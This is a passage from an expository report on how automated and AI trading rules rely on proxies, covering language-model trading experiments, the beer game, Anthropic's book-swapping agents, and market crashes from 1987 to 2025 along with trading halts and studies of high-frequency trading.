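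### Less herding, more agreement

Traders can all make the same trade without herding if they share a signal. In the experiment, each trader gets an independent signal that has a 30% chance of being wrong. If eight traders follow their own signals, the chance that five or more are wrong is about 6%, and the chance that all eight are wrong is less than one in 10,000. If they all follow the same signal instead, because they read the same news report or use the same service to interpret it, the chance that all eight are wrong rises to 30%.

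Traders who follow their signals more closely also act more alike when they all receive the same signal. Based on the second treatment, at least 97% of the AI agents would buy on a shared white signal. Between 51% and 83% of the professionals would buy, and their responses would vary more because some would hesitate or mistakenly trade against the signal.

Hansen and Lee suggest that AI might make markets' reactions more varied by relying on private information, but they acknowledge that traders who use AI to interpret news may get more similar signals. The experiment supplies the signals directly, so it can't show which effect is larger. Ross and colleagues found that different language models react alike to the same description of a share, which suggests that signals would become more similar.

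### Do AI traders create bubbles?

Laboratory markets with human traders have often produced bubbles, even when everyone knows what dividends the asset will pay. Results with language models conflict.

In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues gave models full information about expected dividends and interest rates and let them choose between cash and a risky asset. According to Hansen and Lee, who review this research, prices stayed near the asset's fundamental value, which an agent can calculate from that information. For example, if the asset pays an average dividend of 70 cents for ever and cash earns 5%, it is worth 0.70 divided by 0.05, or $14. This formula probably appears many times in a language model's training data, and the model may rely on it where a person would be tempted by a rising price.

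In other experiments, traders forecast the next price from past prices. Suppose the fundamental value is 60, the interest rate is 5%, and traders on average forecast a price of 66. Demand based on that forecast sets today's price at 60 plus 6/1.05, or about 65.7. The forecast is far above the fundamental value but almost matches the price, so traders learn little from their mistake. The forecast partly fulfils itself, as a bank's forecast does in performative prediction.

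In this kind of forecasting market, Muntoni's *AI Expectations and Market Stability* (2025) finds that language models usually keep prices steadier and closer to the fundamental value than people do. But the result depends on the wording of the instructions and on the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?*, conclude that the models' expectations are not strictly rational but vary less from one agent to another than people's do. Less variation can also make bubbles more likely in such a market, because a bubble needs many traders to make the same error.

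Lopez-Lira (2025), by contrast, reports bubbles among language-model traders in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*. He told his agents to follow particular trading strategies, and they tended to do so whether or not they made money. The results may therefore conflict mostly because of what the experimenters told the agents to do. Models tend to trade near an asset's value when they can calculate it, but will follow a trend if told to. On this evidence, whether AI traders create bubbles depends more on their owners' instructions than on any general tendency of language models.

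### Orders that swing more than sales

Proxies can also fail in a supply chain, where most firms never see what final customers buy and use the orders they receive as a proxy for final demand. In the beer game, a classroom exercise from MIT, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive orders, ship what they can and order more. They pay for holding unsold stock and pay more for orders they cannot fill. Deliveries take several weeks, and only the retailer sees customers' purchases.

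Even a sensible rule can make orders swing widely. Suppose each firm keeps one week's worth of stock, based on its latest incoming orders. It orders what it has just sold plus any change in the stock it wants. For simplicity, goods arrive at once. Sales have been steady at 100 cases a week, then rise to 105 in week 1 and stay there.

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
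|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 110 | 140 |
| 4 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |

The retailer orders 110 cases in week 1, 105 to replace what it sold and 5 to enlarge its stock. The wholesaler treats the whole increase of 10 as new demand and orders another 10 cases to enlarge its own stock. Each firm up the chain doubles the increase in this way, so a 5% rise in sales makes the factory raise production by 80% and then cut it to a fifth of its normal level. Of the 40 extra cases that the distributor orders in week 1, only 5 reflect extra sales and the other 35 enlarge stocks.

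The proxy fails here even though no firm games it. Each firm's rule adds restocking to its orders, so its supplier gets a worse guide to demand. If every firm could see retail sales and based its stock on them, the factory would make 125 cases in week 1 and 105 from week 2 onwards.

People do badly at the beer distribution game. John Sterman analysed the records of 11 teams in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Customer demand rose once, from 4 to 8 cases a week, but factory orders peaked at an average of 32. Teams' costs were about ten times what a good ordering rule would have produced. Sterman attributed this mainly to players paying too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. A player who is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra cases in each week of a four-week delay will eventually receive 40 extra cases.

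In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Croson and Donohue told players how likely each amount of demand was. Orders still swung more as they moved up the supply chain, so the unexpected jump in demand does not fully explain the effect.

Software should be able to track undelivered orders easily, and trials with AI players are fairly encouraging. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a program to play one of the four roles. It ordered almost optimally when its partners followed a sound stock rule. When its partners ordered as people typically do, it did much better than a player following that rule would have. In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2025), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues report that well-designed teams of language-model agents playing these roles had lower costs than teams of students.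 The agents' performance depended on which model they used and what information they shared.

The AI players in these trials work in a supply chain whose goal is to keep total costs low. Firms in real supply chains have separate owners, and a buyer that expects a shortage may order more than it needs to secure a larger share. Better forecasting would not stop this, because the buyer is inflating its orders deliberately. The order is then a proxy for the buyer's needs that the buyer is gaming, as in the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

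### Agents that trade on a short chat

An agent that trades for a person also needs a proxy for what that person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six of the company's offices each brought a book to give away and talked with its model Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. An agent running on Claude then bargained with other people's agents for a book that employee would enjoy. Each employee also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent had inferred their preferences.

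The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with their owners' on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but it is a weak basis for trading. If an agent swaps one book for another that it ranks higher, and its ranking is as accurate for those two books as for the average pair, its owner would have preferred to keep the first book 39% of the time.

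Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents did not know about their owners, and less to how they traded. The researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did. Better bargaining would do little to reduce the larger part of the shortfall, because agents would only get more of what they wrongly believe their owners want.

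The 61% figure measures a proxy that was already poor before any trade took place. Nobody had a reason to mislead their own agent, and the only thing at stake was a book that its owner was happy to give away. A longer conversation would probably have improved the match, but it might also have given other agents more to exploit if they could find out what an owner wanted most.

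## Market breaks in which automated rules sold together

Market records show what happened when automated rules sold with real money at stake and other traders were free to respond. But nobody can rerun a crash without the rules, and bad news, debt and panic usually contributed to the same fall. Even when investigators knew who had sold and when, they often disagreed about how much the rules had added to it.

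### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurers sold as share prices fell, following computer models that set the ratio of shares to cash. Carlson (2007) explains in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that most of them sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index such as the S&P 500. Futures were cheaper to trade, and many insurers had no authority to sell their clients' shares. They ran the models only periodically and then sold in batches. A member of the presidential task force that investigated the crash recalls in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that portfolio insurance covered $60–90 billion of shares.

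The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, after the government reported a larger trade deficit than investors expected and news broke of a bill to end tax benefits for takeovers. By Friday evening the S&P 500 had lost over 9% in the week, and the portfolio insurers had fallen behind on the sales their models required. Some institutions guessed that these sales were coming and sold first. On Monday 19 October the insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, and three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, quotes the task force's estimate that insurers made up over 40% of that day's futures volume, excluding floor traders' trades. The S&P 500 fell about 20% that day and its futures 29%.

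The selling also distorted an indicator that other traders used. At 10:00 on Monday, 95 of the stocks in the S&P 500, making up 30% of its value, had not started trading because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. The published index still used their old prices, so it was too high. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between futures and share prices, sold shares expecting to get close to those prices but got much less. They then bought futures to cover themselves, which briefly pushed prices up.

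Several events on Tuesday may have stopped the fall. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve promised to supply cash to the financial system. *The Federal Reserve’s Response to the 1987 Market Crash* adds that the New York Fed phoned large banks to encourage them to lend. Shares rose at the opening but fell again. They recovered when the Chicago futures exchange suspended trading at 12:15, dropped when it reopened about an hour later, and then rose through the afternoon as companies announced share buybacks.

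The view that falling prices triggered automated selling, which pushed prices down further, became known as the cascade theory. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes it as perhaps the most widely held explanation. The presidential task force gave portfolio insurance more weight than any other official inquiry did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, called futures strategies "a significant factor" but not the sole cause. The futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), thought a cascade could explain at most a limited, short-term adjustment between futures and share prices. The *Final Report* (1988) of the futures exchange's own committee found that selling hit Chicago and New York at the same time. This is evidence against the claim that futures trading pulled down a calm stock market, but it doesn't rule out portfolio insurers as a cause,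 because they sold in both places.

Shiller thought investors' state of mind might matter more. He surveyed 605 individual and 284 institutional investors just after the crash. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had thought or talked about the 1929 crash in the days before. Only 5.5% of the institutions used portfolio insurance, while 10.2% had some policy of selling after losses, as did 10.1% of wealthy individuals. Some investors were therefore following much the same rule without a computer. But a count of investors doesn't show how much each one sold, and a few portfolio insurers sold a great deal.

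Over four days the insurers sold $13.75 billion of futures and shares, or 0.63% of the market's value. The main objection to blaming them was that these sales were too small. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate price impact from about 400,000 orders in individual US shares and scale it up to whole markets using a theory of how trading speeds differ. By their formula, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by 17%, about half the actual fall of 32% between 14 and 20 October.

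Kyle and Obizhaeva also recalculate a forecast that Hayne Leland gave Congress three months before the crash. Leland said that a 100-point drop in the Dow Jones index, about 4%, could require portfolio insurers to sell $4 billion. He expected the market to absorb the sales, but by Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula they would have lowered prices by almost another 4%. That is a loop gain just below 1, and in the simple model a small shock grows without limit once the gain reaches 1. The estimate extrapolates from single shares to the entire market, so it could be far off. Still, the estimate and the trading records together suggest that the insurers were a major cause of the crash, probably alongside investors who feared another 1929.

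The indicator mostly worked for the insurers, who wanted to limit their clients' losses, because falling prices measured those losses correctly. The main problem was that the insurers all had to sell at once.

### Quantitative equity funds in August 2007

The funds that lost money in August 2007 used computers to score shares on indicators such as recent price changes and the ratio of price to profit. They bought high-scoring shares and sold low-scoring ones short, meaning they borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. They were betting on the difference between the two groups rather than on the market as a whole. The expected gains were small, so the funds used debt to multiply them. If a fund holds $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for each dollar of capital, it loses 16% of its capital when its shares fall by 2% and those it has shorted rise by 2%.

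The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo studied the episode by applying a simple rule of this type to actual share prices. The rule bought the previous day's worst performers and shorted the best. It lost heavily on 7, 8 and 9 August and recovered most of the loss on 10 August. Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had shorted, which forced those funds to cut their positions too.

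The quick rebound fits this explanation better than it fits bad news about the companies, which would have changed prices for longer. But Khandani and Lo inferred the sales from prices without seeing the funds' trades. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study because nobody has data on the size of the sales.

For three days, the scores predicted returns in the wrong direction because too many funds had traded on them. Debt made this brief proxy failure expensive, since a fund using the same scores without debt could have waited until Friday and lost little.

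### The sell program of 6 May 2010

On the morning of 6 May 2010, worries about Greece's debts lowered the S&P 500 by 3%. That afternoon the American fund company Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (a type of S&P 500 future), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by the staffs of the two US market regulators, reconstructs what happened.

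The firm's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was completed. It used trading volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. Two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

The program started at 2:32 p.m. in New York. Its first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers trade many times a second and rarely hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who bought the futures and sold shares, passing the selling pressure on to the stock market. CNNMoney (2010) reported from the official findings that the algorithm sent more sell orders as these buyers resold and volume rose. Between 2:40 and 2:45 the futures price fell by 5.1%.

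At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices then began to recover, and by 3:08 they were almost back to their level before the drop. Many individual shares were still falling when futures prices began to rise. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had traded at about $40, briefly sold for one cent.

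The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly the six minutes after it. It therefore sold more than twice as fast while the price was rising, so its selling could do great damage only when buyers were scarce.

### Why volume misled the algorithm

Trading volume measures how often contracts change hands, but a large seller needs to know how many contracts other people are willing to keep. On an ordinary day the two probably rise and fall together. In a panic, traders may pass the same contracts to each other faster and faster, which raises volume without adding buyers who want to keep them.

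*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines every E-mini trade on that day and the previous three. Sixteen high-frequency accounts took part in about a third of the volume on the earlier days, but together they never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts. The program was set to sell nearly 19 times as many. According to the CFTC report, these traders bought and sold over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds just before the pause, but increased their net holdings by only about 200.

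The algorithm's own sales added to volume, which raised the indicator it used to set its next sales. Suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute, the algorithm starts by selling 9% of that, or 1,800, and each contract it sells changes hands five times, counting the first sale, before someone keeps it. The 1,800 sales add 9,000 to volume, so the algorithm sells 2,610 in the next minute. Volume then rises to about 33,000, and the algorithm sells about 2,970. Its sales level off near 3,270 a minute, 82% above where they started, although no more people want to keep the contracts. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the algorithm would sell more every minute until it finished.

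The number of resales is unknown, and fear and arbitrage would have raised volume anyway. But the records show that high volume was no longer a sign of high liquidity. Volume over the whole day was more than double its recent average, yet when the exchange paused trading, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

Waddell & Reed later defended the sale by the same measure, trading volume. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the day's 5.7 million and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. The day's total included trading caused by the crash itself.

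Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that even normal volume is misleading when people compare markets. Many fund managers try to sell no more than 5% or 10% of a day's volume, which works reasonably well for a single share. But they estimate that one day of trading in the US stock market contains as much activity as 225 days in a typical individual share, so selling 5% of a day's index-futures volume is like selling 5% of that share's daily volume every day for 225 days. In their formula, if one market has 1,000 times the dollar volume of another, selling the same percentage of volume moves its price ten times as far relative to its usual swings.

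Volume was a reasonable guide to how much selling the market could absorb until trading by the algorithm and others made it unreliable. The algorithm had no limit on price or speed that could have compensated for the error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure combines the extremal variant, because conditions were outside the normal range, with the causal variant, because the sales themselves raised volume.

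### The dispute over the cause of the flash crash

The order's size alone explains little of the fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva value the contracts at $4.4 billion, and their formula predicts that selling that much at a normal pace would lower prices by 0.6%. The program sold about 15 times as fast as the earlier orders. If the temporary price impact rises in proportion to speed, as one of their models assumes, the predicted fall is about 9%, more than the actual 5.1%. Speed could therefore account for the crash, but the calculation is too rough to show that it did. They suggest that traders take very fast selling as a sign of terrible news and lower their prices, then raise them again when no news arrives.

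Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. An earlier version of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger it but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The published version instead emphasizes that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell.

The two conclusions are compatible because a trading rule can deepen a crash without changing. High-frequency traders normally bought as the price rose over a few seconds and sold as it fell. They did the same on 6 May, and aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause as prices fell further. The relationship between price changes and the holdings of slower market makers did change, which fits the idea that they became less willing to buy.

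High-frequency traders' limited capacity to hold contracts probably mattered more than their aggressive trading. As the price fell, large investors who were reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Arbitrageurs and other short-term traders took most of the rest. The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show whether high-frequency traders cancelled buy orders before anyone could trade against them.

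In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen find suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the futures and share markets broke down. The seller then had to depend on buyers in one market, although there may have been plenty in the other.

In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone accepted them. If other traders' programs treated the queue of orders as a sign of real supply, this would be the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this explanation with the exchange's full record of orders to the millisecond. They found unusually many sell orders well above the market price before the crash, but on the days they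 sampled, imbalances that far from the current price had almost no relationship with later price changes. They concluded that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, though they couldn't rule out that a program happened to react to such orders.

Aldrich and colleagues found that the data were consistent with the official explanation, a large and badly executed sale in an already nervous market. They also compared the day of the crash with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon but without a sudden crash, so heavy message traffic alone was not enough to cause one.

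Aldrich and colleagues also reported, as a preliminary finding, that reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund began to arrive late around the time the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system labelled the trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the data, or frantic trading may have caused the delay.

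Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". That seems right about the conditions necessary for the crash. But the sell program is the best-supported trigger, and giving it a price limit or a slower schedule would have been an easy precaution.

### Short-volatility products in February 2018

Some exchange-traded products let investors bet that the US stock market would stay calm. They sold futures on the VIX, an index that uses option prices to measure how much investors expect the S&P 500 to swing. Each day the issuer adjusted the futures position to match the product's assets.

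Suppose an inverse product has assets of $1 billion and has sold $1 billion of these futures. If the futures rise by 20%, the product loses $200 million, which leaves $800 million of assets, while its short position grows to $1.2 billion. The issuer has to buy $400 million of futures to make the position equal to the assets again. A product that promises double the daily rise holds $2 billion of futures for the same $1 billion of assets. After the same rise, it has $1.4 billion of assets and $2.4 billion of futures but needs $2.8 billion, so its issuer also has to buy $400 million. The two purchases therefore add together, even though the products' investors hold opposite bets.

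On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell by about 4% and VIX futures rose. Late in the day, the issuers of inverse VIX products all had to buy these futures to rebalance, in a fairly small market. Traders who knew the rebalancing formula could buy before them. The VIX more than doubled, its largest one-day rise up to then, and the best-known inverse product, XIV, lost over 90% of its value. The buying ended partly because such products had so little value left to rebalance. Credit Suisse, its issuer, closed XIV.

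Economists at the Bank for International Settlements called this mechanical buying a key factor in the jump in volatility. They had less reason to blame it for the earlier fall in shares. The buying made the indicator less reliable, because the price of VIX futures came to reflect how many futures the issuers had to buy as well as how much investors expected shares to swing. Kyle and Obizhaeva cite economist Tugkan Tuzun's 2012 study of products that apply the same kind of rule to financial shares. In 2008 and 2009, a 1% fall in those shares would have made the products sell about $1 billion, enough by the formula to lower prices by roughly another 1%.

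### Forced gilt sales in September 2022

British pension funds promise payments far into the future. The present value of these promises rises when interest rates fall, so many pension funds held long-term government bonds, called gilts, whose prices also rise when rates fall. To own enough gilts while also investing in other assets, they borrowed through liability-driven investment funds. The managers of these funds had to sell gilts or obtain more cash if leverage went above a limit.

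On 23 September 2022 the British government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and gilt prices dropped. If a fund with leverage of 3 lost 20% on its gilts, its leverage doubled to 6, and it had to sell half of its remaining gilts to get back to 3. Many funds had to sell within days, and pension trustees often took longer than that to supply cash.

The loop stopped on 28 September, when the Bank of England offered to buy long-term gilts. It bought about £19 billion of gilts and gave the funds until 14 October to raise capital. Bank staff later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices, a firmer attribution than is possible for most crashes.

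Leverage correctly showed that the funds had less capital to protect their lenders, but it was a poor measure of the financial health of the pension schemes that invested in them. Higher interest rates had reduced the value of the pensions the schemes owed, and many schemes were better funded than before. This mismatch existed before anyone sold, so borrowing and synchronised selling are enough to explain the crisis without Goodhart's law. People also carried out many of the sales themselves.

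### Crypto liquidations in October 2025

Crypto exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money against collateral, often other tokens. The exchange's software continually values the collateral and, if it falls below the required amount, closes the customer's positions at once, whereas a broker might wait hours or days.

On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and crypto prices fell. Exchanges closed the positions of customers who were short of collateral, which pushed prices lower and left more customers short. The data company CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of liquidations in about a day. When losing customers' collateral did not cover what winning customers were owed, some exchanges closed winning positions too.

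The largest exchange, Binance, accepted as collateral a token, USDe, designed to stay worth one dollar. Binance valued it at the price on its own market, where it fell to about 65 cents while trading close to a dollar elsewhere. A customer who owed $80 and had pledged 100 tokens then appeared to have only $65 of collateral. Selling the tokens to cover the debt lowered Binance's price further, so the liquidation rule made the price it relied on less accurate. Two other tokens, which represented deposits of ether and solana, also lost their normal price relationship with those coins.

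The rule would have been less fragile if Binance had also used prices from other markets and each token's redemption value. After the crash, Binance added redemption values to its formula for some tokens and paid about $283 million in compensation. It said the three tokens fell below their redemption values only after the worst of the general fall. If so, its pricing caused unnecessary liquidations on Binance but did not start the crash. The tariff threat and heavy borrowing explain the wider fall at least as well.

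### Crashes without automated rules

Very similar crashes have happened without computers making the decisions. Kyle and Obizhaeva apply their formula to three of them.

| Episode | Who sold | Amount | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1929 | Investors who had borrowed to buy shares | $1.18 billion in a week | 46% | 25% |
| 22 October 1987 | George Soros's fund | $310 million in minutes | 6% | 22% |
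| January 2008 | The French bank Société Générale | €50 billion in three days | 11% | 9% |

In 1929, as in the gilt crisis, a loop formed in which lenders demanded repayment when prices fell and investors had to sell. Kyle and Obizhaeva think the fall was smaller than predicted partly because New York bankers put together about $750 million to buy shares and some brokers relaxed their lending terms, which spread the selling over several weeks.

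Three days after Black Monday, Soros's fund sold 2,400 futures contracts around the opening, with instructions to accept a price over 20% below the previous close. The price fell to that level and recovered within about two hours. This sale is the closest match to the flash crash, and it shows that a person's hurried order can produce the same pattern as a badly designed algorithm.

Société Générale was closing positions that its trader Jérôme Kerviel had secretly built up. The bank said its sales made up no more than 8% of turnover on any futures exchange and so had no serious effect. This is the same reliance on volume as in 2010, but here by a bank's managers. The close match with the formula supports it only moderately, because other bad news was lowering European share prices that week.

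A crash can therefore happen without automated rules. With the same debt but no computers, most of the loop that operated in 2022 would remain. Automated rules can make a crash more likely, however, by committing many owners in advance to sell at the same time and by completing the sales before new buyers arrive.

### Trading halts

A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive. American exchanges introduced market-wide pauses after the 1987 crash, according to Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The futures exchange's pause in 2010 lasted five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete a trade. An auction then set a single reopening price.

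The 2010 recovery is the best-known evidence that trading halts help, but the late reports that Aldrich and colleagues discovered began to carry a warning label at almost the same moment. The halt may have helped by stopping sales while buyers returned, or by giving the reporting system time to catch up, and a single recovery isn't enough to tell which.

Pausing trading on only one exchange can make a price drop worse. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in some shares that afternoon, but other exchanges kept trading them. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reports that orders for shares in Accenture and two other companies went to venues that may have had fewer buyers, and that the three share prices kept falling while futures were already rising. Accenture's one-cent trades came after the New York Stock Exchange had paused trading in its shares.

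Expecting a trading halt can also cause selling, which economists call the magnet effect. On Black Monday the SEC's chairman said that at some point he would want to discuss a "very temporary" halt with the exchange. The news led to rumours that the market would close, and Carlson reports that traders sold because they feared being unable to sell later.

China's experience suggests that the levels that trigger a trading halt matter. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in its main index of large shares and an early close after a 7% fall. After the pause, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. The market reached both limits that day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities withdrew the system that evening. Investors were already worried about the economy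 and the currency, so shares might have fallen anyway, but the speed of the second drop after each pause fits the magnet effect.

The American pauses of March 2020 went more smoothly. As the COVID pandemic spread, shares fell to the 7% limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and losses never reached the second limit of 13%. On three of the four days, however, the market closed below the level that had set off the pause.

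Trading halts suit some of these crashes much better than others. When an algorithm is selling faster than people can respond, as in 2010, even a short pause may bring back buyers who already have the money. In a crisis like the one in September 2022, the sellers still need cash when trading resumes. A pause of several days might have given pension trustees time to supply it, but it would also have stopped everyone else from selling gilts, including funds that needed the money to meet other debts.

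## Statistical studies of automated trading in ordinary markets

Data on ordinary trading can show how often automated traders act alike without doing harm, which crash reports can't show because investigators study crashes only after something has gone wrong. It is hard to work out what the same market would have done with less automation, and the studies differ mainly in what they use for that comparison.

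### Computers in the currency market

*Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2009) used unusually good data from an electronic platform that handled most of the world's trading between dealers in three currency pairs: euro–dollar, dollar–yen and euro–yen. The platform recorded whether each order came from a person at a keyboard or from a directly connected computer, so the researchers could see how much people and computers had each bought and sold in every minute of 2006 and 2007.

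The researchers measured how similar the programs' strategies were by how often computers traded with each other. Suppose computers place half of the standing offers and half of the orders that accept them. If they act independently, a quarter of all trades should have a computer on both sides. If the programs all try to buy at once, few will sell to each other, and the proportion drops below a quarter. In the data, computers traded with each other less often than they would by chance, and the researchers concluded that the programs' strategies were less varied than people's.

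Volatility was no higher when computers traded more, and if anything it was slightly lower. But owners choose when to run their programs, and if they switch them off in turbulent hours, the programs will appear to reduce volatility even if they have no effect. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using the number of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading, which doesn't change in response to one turbulent day. However, that number grew over the period along with much else in the market, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

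With data going back to 2003, Chaboud and colleagues (2012) found that computers helped keep the exchange rates between the euro, dollar and yen consistent. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 110 yen, a euro should cost 154 yen. If it doesn't, a program can profit from the price difference until its trades remove it. Programs that look for the same differences will trade alike. In the published version, Chaboud and colleagues (2014) conclude that this correlation between programs' trades does not appear to harm the market, "at least not on average". The data end in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis.

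*Interactions among high frequency traders* (2015), a Bank of England paper on British shares, found that high-frequency firms' orders were more alike than those of investment banks, but that the price changes accompanying the firms' common trading tended to last. This suggests that the firms were responding to the same genuine information, which might have moved prices just as far without them.

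### Share prices that move together

Chi-X, a fast electronic exchange that suited high-frequency traders, began trading different groups of European shares on different dates from 2007, which allows a better comparison. In *High frequency trading and co-movement in financial markets*, Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putniņš (2018) compared shares already on Chi-X with shares that were not, using 1,311 shares from 12 countries. They measured high-frequency trading by the number of order messages relative to the value traded.

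On average, movements in the national market explained about 41% of the variation in a share's daily returns. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in high-frequency trading raised this figure by about 7 percentage points. An investor can diversify away only the part that the market doesn't explain, which would shrink from 59% to 52%. The gap between buying and selling prices roughly halved, so high-frequency traders made trading cheaper on average. But liquidity, the ease of trading a share, also moved together more across shares, which made it more likely that many would become expensive to trade at the same time.

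The researchers estimate that 35% of the increase in return co-movement came from prices reflecting market-wide news sooner, which makes prices more accurate. Another 9% came through improved liquidity, which may have attracted large investors who trade many shares together. They attribute most of the remaining 56% to similar high-frequency strategies, but that 56% is only what was left after they accounted for the other two causes, and they did not observe individual firms' trades.

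The comparison assumes that joining Chi-X affected co-movement only through high-frequency trading. The researchers adjusted for changes in volume, volatility and the splitting of trade between venues, and removed time trends common to all shares. But the financial crisis struck during the sample, and if it affected shares on Chi-X differently from the rest, some of that difference could remain. The most heavily traded third of shares showed no significant effect, even though high-frequency trading grew most there. Malceniece and colleagues suggest that dealers already watched those shares closely. That would explain why news could not spread much faster there, but it is less clear why similar trading strategies would have had no effect.

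### Who buys when prices jump

In *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018) studied the largest ten-second price moves in American shares, using data that identified high-frequency traders. When a single share moved sharply, these traders on average supplied liquidity, buying when others were selling or selling when others were buying. When several shares moved sharply at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. There was little sign that they had caused the moves.

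*Do designated market makers provide liquidity* (2026) finds the same split among firms that have agreed with an exchange to keep quoting prices. A plausible reason is limited capital. A firm that can afford to lose $1 million can use all of it to support one falling share, but if fifty shares fall together, it may reach its limit after buying a little of each. High-frequency traders' limited capacity also mattered in the 2010 crash.

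These studies describe what traders did during extreme price moves, but they do not use an outside event that changed how many traders were present. They also miss episodes in which high-frequency traders absorbed a large sale and the price barely moved, so the samples probably understate how often these traders help. The time scale also matters. *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events* (Desagre, Laly and colleagues, 2019) found the behaviour of high-frequency traders ambiguous in crashes lasting 1.5 seconds.

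Bad weather allows a cleaner test of how speed affects markets. The fastest traders send prices between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain or snow interrupts the signal. Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, reports that liquidity improved and volatility fell during these interruptions, when the fastest traders lost their lead. Because trading doesn't affect the weather, this is stronger causal evidence than most. It is consistent with the fall in trading costs after Chi-X arrived, because computers kept trading during the interruptions. The harm came from some traders being faster than others, which lets them trade against a slower firm's price before that firm can update it.

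### Funds that trade against the market

Target-date funds hold a planned mix of shares and bonds for people retiring around a given year. Like the 60/40 fund described earlier, they buy shares after a fall and sell after a rise. Jonathan Parker, Antoinette Schoar and Yang Sun compared shares that these funds owned heavily, usually through other mutual funds, with similar shares that they owned less. After the stock market had done well, the heavily owned shares had lower returns, as expected if the funds were selling them.

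Target-date funds don't choose shares at random, so the two groups of shares may differ in other ways that affect returns after a boom. The direction of the effect still fits the rule well. The funds' trades are strongly correlated but dampen price moves, so correlation alone is a poor way to judge danger. The funds also pass part of a stock market shock to the bond market, because they usually sell bonds to pay for the shares they buy after a fall.

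### Hedge funds that use AI

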